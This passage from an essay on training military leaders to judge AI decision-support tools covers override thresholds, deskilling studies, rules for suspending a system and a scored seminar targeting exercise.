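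The method for setting a threshold is based more on arithmetic than on experiments with students. A leader can learn the formula in a few minutes, but an instructor would have to test whether she still applies it during an operation.

She should also ask how old the data are and how the developers tested the system. The strike at Minab suggests the harm that can result when nobody asks about dates. Pfaff lists the data's origin and quality, calibration, and performance in different settings among the grounds for trusting software that describes the present. She cannot tell from a figure of 95 percent accuracy how well the software performs on vehicles under snow. When software predicts an enemy's intentions, she can ask which other explanations the staff considered and what they would expect to see if the software were wrong. The case for teaching these questions rests on investigations of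 past mistakes, which cannot show that a course makes people ask them.

Leaders also decide how to divide work between people and software. Silver and colleagues describe several arrangements, which the river headquarters could use for different tasks. In full delegation, software routes the fuel trucks by itself. In interaction, it ranks the crossing sites and an officer chooses among them. In aggregation, an officer and the software separately estimate the chance of an attack, and the staff combines the two numbers. Noll and McConnell, in *Designing AI Integration*, quote the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one. Unlike chess players, who find out who won, a staff has to create its own way to measure how well its process works.

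A reviewer then has to know when to overrule the machine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about 75 percent of all trials, while people responded appropriately in about 64 percent, so they would have done better by always following it. More detailed displays made people follow the advice more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

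The overrides would still have been worthwhile if accepting bad advice were more than about twice as harmful as rejecting good advice. The leader has to tell her reviewers how she weighs those two mistakes, because they cannot infer this from the software's accuracy.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend practising on cases where the machine is wrong, telling planners to break models in training before using them in operations. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, similarly argues in Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* that units should practise with AI that is wrong, unavailable or under enemy manipulation, just as they practise with map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. He also describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, those crews followed them more often than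 crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before acting. Staff exercises should therefore record who raised a doubt and how others responded, as well as the final decision.

### Losing the skill to check

Officers who let software draft every plan may gradually lose the ability to judge plans or to work when the network is down. The most discussed evidence comes from a Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. Margondai and colleagues report serious objections. The patients differed between the two periods, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

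A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
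| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After its removal, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The trial was small, though, and its results don't rule out a loss of around five percentage points in either group.

These doctors still did the whole procedure themselves, while the software only pointed out growths. Software that drafts a plan takes over more of the thinking, so experiments on puzzles and programming may be closer to staff work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse when they later had to work alone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain part of the difference. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study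 by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They also did not save a significant amount of time.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are developing new ones. Maven's count of more than 100,000 users cannot show whether the lieutenants among them are learning to plan.

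*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that led people to hand over less of their thinking to AI, and concluded that using AI less does not by itself make them better at working alone. The staff college's practice of teaching planning before introducing AI is therefore sensible. The college could check whether the practice works by having students plan without software again at the end of the year.

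### People and machines that learn together

In co-learning, an officer learns where the software fails while her corrections improve it. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this process. Their invented team has an hour to plan a cyber operation against a city's air defences and weigh the likely harm to civilians. The model tracks human expertise, the AI's competence, trust, workload, how far the partners share a picture of the situation, and how much authority the AI has. Its authority changes at this rate:

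0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared picture − 0.25 × uncertainty

The team starts with trust at 0.40, the shared picture at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 and the AI's authority rises. The last two terms cancel. Under this formula, if trust dropped to zero and nothing else changed, the AI would keep all its existing authority. Few commanders would choose that rule, and the fault is easy to find when the rule is written as a formula.

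In the simulation, both partners learn from each other for about half an hour. Trust then collapses and the team abruptly withdraws the AI's authority, which wrecks the plan. Maathuis and Cools chose the simulation's values themselves, so the result shows what their assumptions imply and is not evidence of how officers behave. They also cite an experiment in which structured lessons improved people's understanding of a search-and-rescue robot they worked with, but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. An officer who can explain the software well may still not work well with it, and her knowledge may be out of date after the next update.

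### Deciding when to stop

A senior leader should settle in advance what would make her suspend a system. Suppose its supplier says that 5 percent of its nominations are wrong, and her staff independently checks a random 20. She could pause if at least two were wrong, or wait until at least four were:

| | Pause at 2 errors | Pause at 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pausing if 5% are really wrong | 26% | 2% |
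| Chance of pausing if 20% are really wrong | 93% | 59% |

The stricter rule would pause a good system about a quarter of the time, but it would seldom let a bad one continue. If a few hours' pause does much less harm than several mistaken strikes, she should choose the stricter rule.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also calls for abort criteria and a clear division of authority between people and machines. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, with decision logs that others can audit. These proposals have not been trialled. The 18th Airborne Corps' operators did switch off failing algorithms, but they had seen the failures in regular exercises.

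### A seminar exercise

A class could practise much of this in a morning. For example, each student could receive files on 20 buildings, and the instructors would know which 12 are military.

Before opening a file, the student writes down how many times worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. If she writes nine, her threshold for striking is 90 percent. For each building, she records her own probability, looks at the software's score, records a final probability and decides whether to strike. At 90 seconds a file, the exercise takes half an hour.

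The software gives 15 buildings a 95 percent chance of being military, and 11 of them are. The other four are former barracks that now house civilians, but the software has only old photographs of them. It gives the remaining five buildings a 20 percent chance, and one of those is military. Students can click on any photograph to see its date. Two of the 11 military buildings also have old photographs, so an old date is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that a building is civilian.

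The instructors score each student's decisions by total loss, with 9 for a wrong strike and 1 for a missed target. They score her final probabilities with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Three students might do as follows:

| | Wrong strikes | Missed targets | Loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software | 4 | 1 | 37 | 0.222 |
| Answers 50 percent to everything and never strikes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0.250 |
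| Holds fire when the photograph is old | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.109 |

The student who follows the software has a better Brier score than the one who never strikes, but does three times as much harm. An instructor who scored only the probabilities would therefore wrongly rank the first student higher. The third student lowers her estimate to 40 percent for the six buildings with old photographs and accepts the software's numbers for the rest.

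The ratio also changes the ranking. If the class considered a wrong strike only twice as bad as a missed target, the total penalty would be 9 for following the software and still 12 for never striking. Students who chose different ratios would then have a specific disagreement to discuss.

The next round should have new files and a different fault, or students will learn only to check dates. In another round, all the advice should be sound, because students who see only errors may start rejecting everything. A round without software would show how well students judge alone.

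Finally, each student acts as a senior leader and writes a standing order for someone else to follow. The order specifies which strikes need a new photograph, when to suspend the software and who may hold fire. The instructors apply it to new files and score the result. To find out whether the teaching works, they could teach the lesson to a random half of the class before the first round and to the other half after it, then retest everyone on new cases three months later.

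### How technical a general must be

Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, who teaches AI Basics, tells students that AI is "just another weapon system" and that they should know how it works, as they do with a rifle. Pfaff emphasizes technical knowledge less and compares judging a human-machine team to judging whether a combat unit suits its mission.

For staff officers, Williams has the better argument. In the November wargame, the model could hold only a limited amount of text, and the officers had to brief it again when the game exceeded that limit. A planner who did not know about the limit might have assumed that the model's answers still took the earlier briefing into account.

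A general needs to know enough about probability to question a claim of 95 percent accuracy, and enough about testing to ask where the figure came from, but does not need to know how to build an agent. A very short course could do harm, because in the nine-country aircraft survey, people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it more than people with the least. A course should therefore end with a test in which some of the AI's advice is wrong.

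### Wargames or courses

In *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credits naval wargames between the world wars with teaching American officers how to use aircraft carriers, and says this helped them at the Battle of Midway in 1942. Elsewhere ARI calls wargaming "the only tool" the US military has to prepare leaders for crises driven by AI. That is an overstatement, since reading a short text was enough to improve officials' probability judgements. The victory at Midway also doesn't show how the same officers would have fought without the games.

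Wargames and courses probably teach different things. A wargame lets a staff experience time pressure and disagreement, but it involves few decisions, and luck and teammates affect the result. A drill with known answers measures an individual's judgement better but leaves out the pressure. Hay proposes studying officers who use AI at the Army's combat training centres, varying their fatigue and stress to see when they start accepting bad advice. A war college could start more cheaply by randomly assigning some seminars to extra drills and others to an extra wargame, then testing all of them on the same new cases.

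### When there is no time to judge

Education may not help much if an officer has ninety seconds for each target. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will follow AI without further scrutiny as they grow more confident in it, especially under time pressure. Annett and Giordano warn that AI removes the friction that used to make people stop and think.

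The leader who sets the tempo can still use what she has learned. If a proper check takes six minutes and she has four qualified reviewers, her headquarters can check 40 targets an hour. If her orders require 80, she can ask for more reviewers, strike fewer targets, or tell her superior how many will go unchecked. If he still insists on 80, he accepts a risk that more training for the reviewers will not remove.

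Concern for their careers may also discourage commanders from overruling an AI. Hay argues that a commander who follows her own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say that she used the most advanced tool available. An officer who learned in a seminar to hold fire may not do so if she expects to be punished for it. Standing orders could state that she may refuse a recommendation when the data are old or the sources conflict, and a log of her reasons would help her defend the decision if the target turned out to be real.
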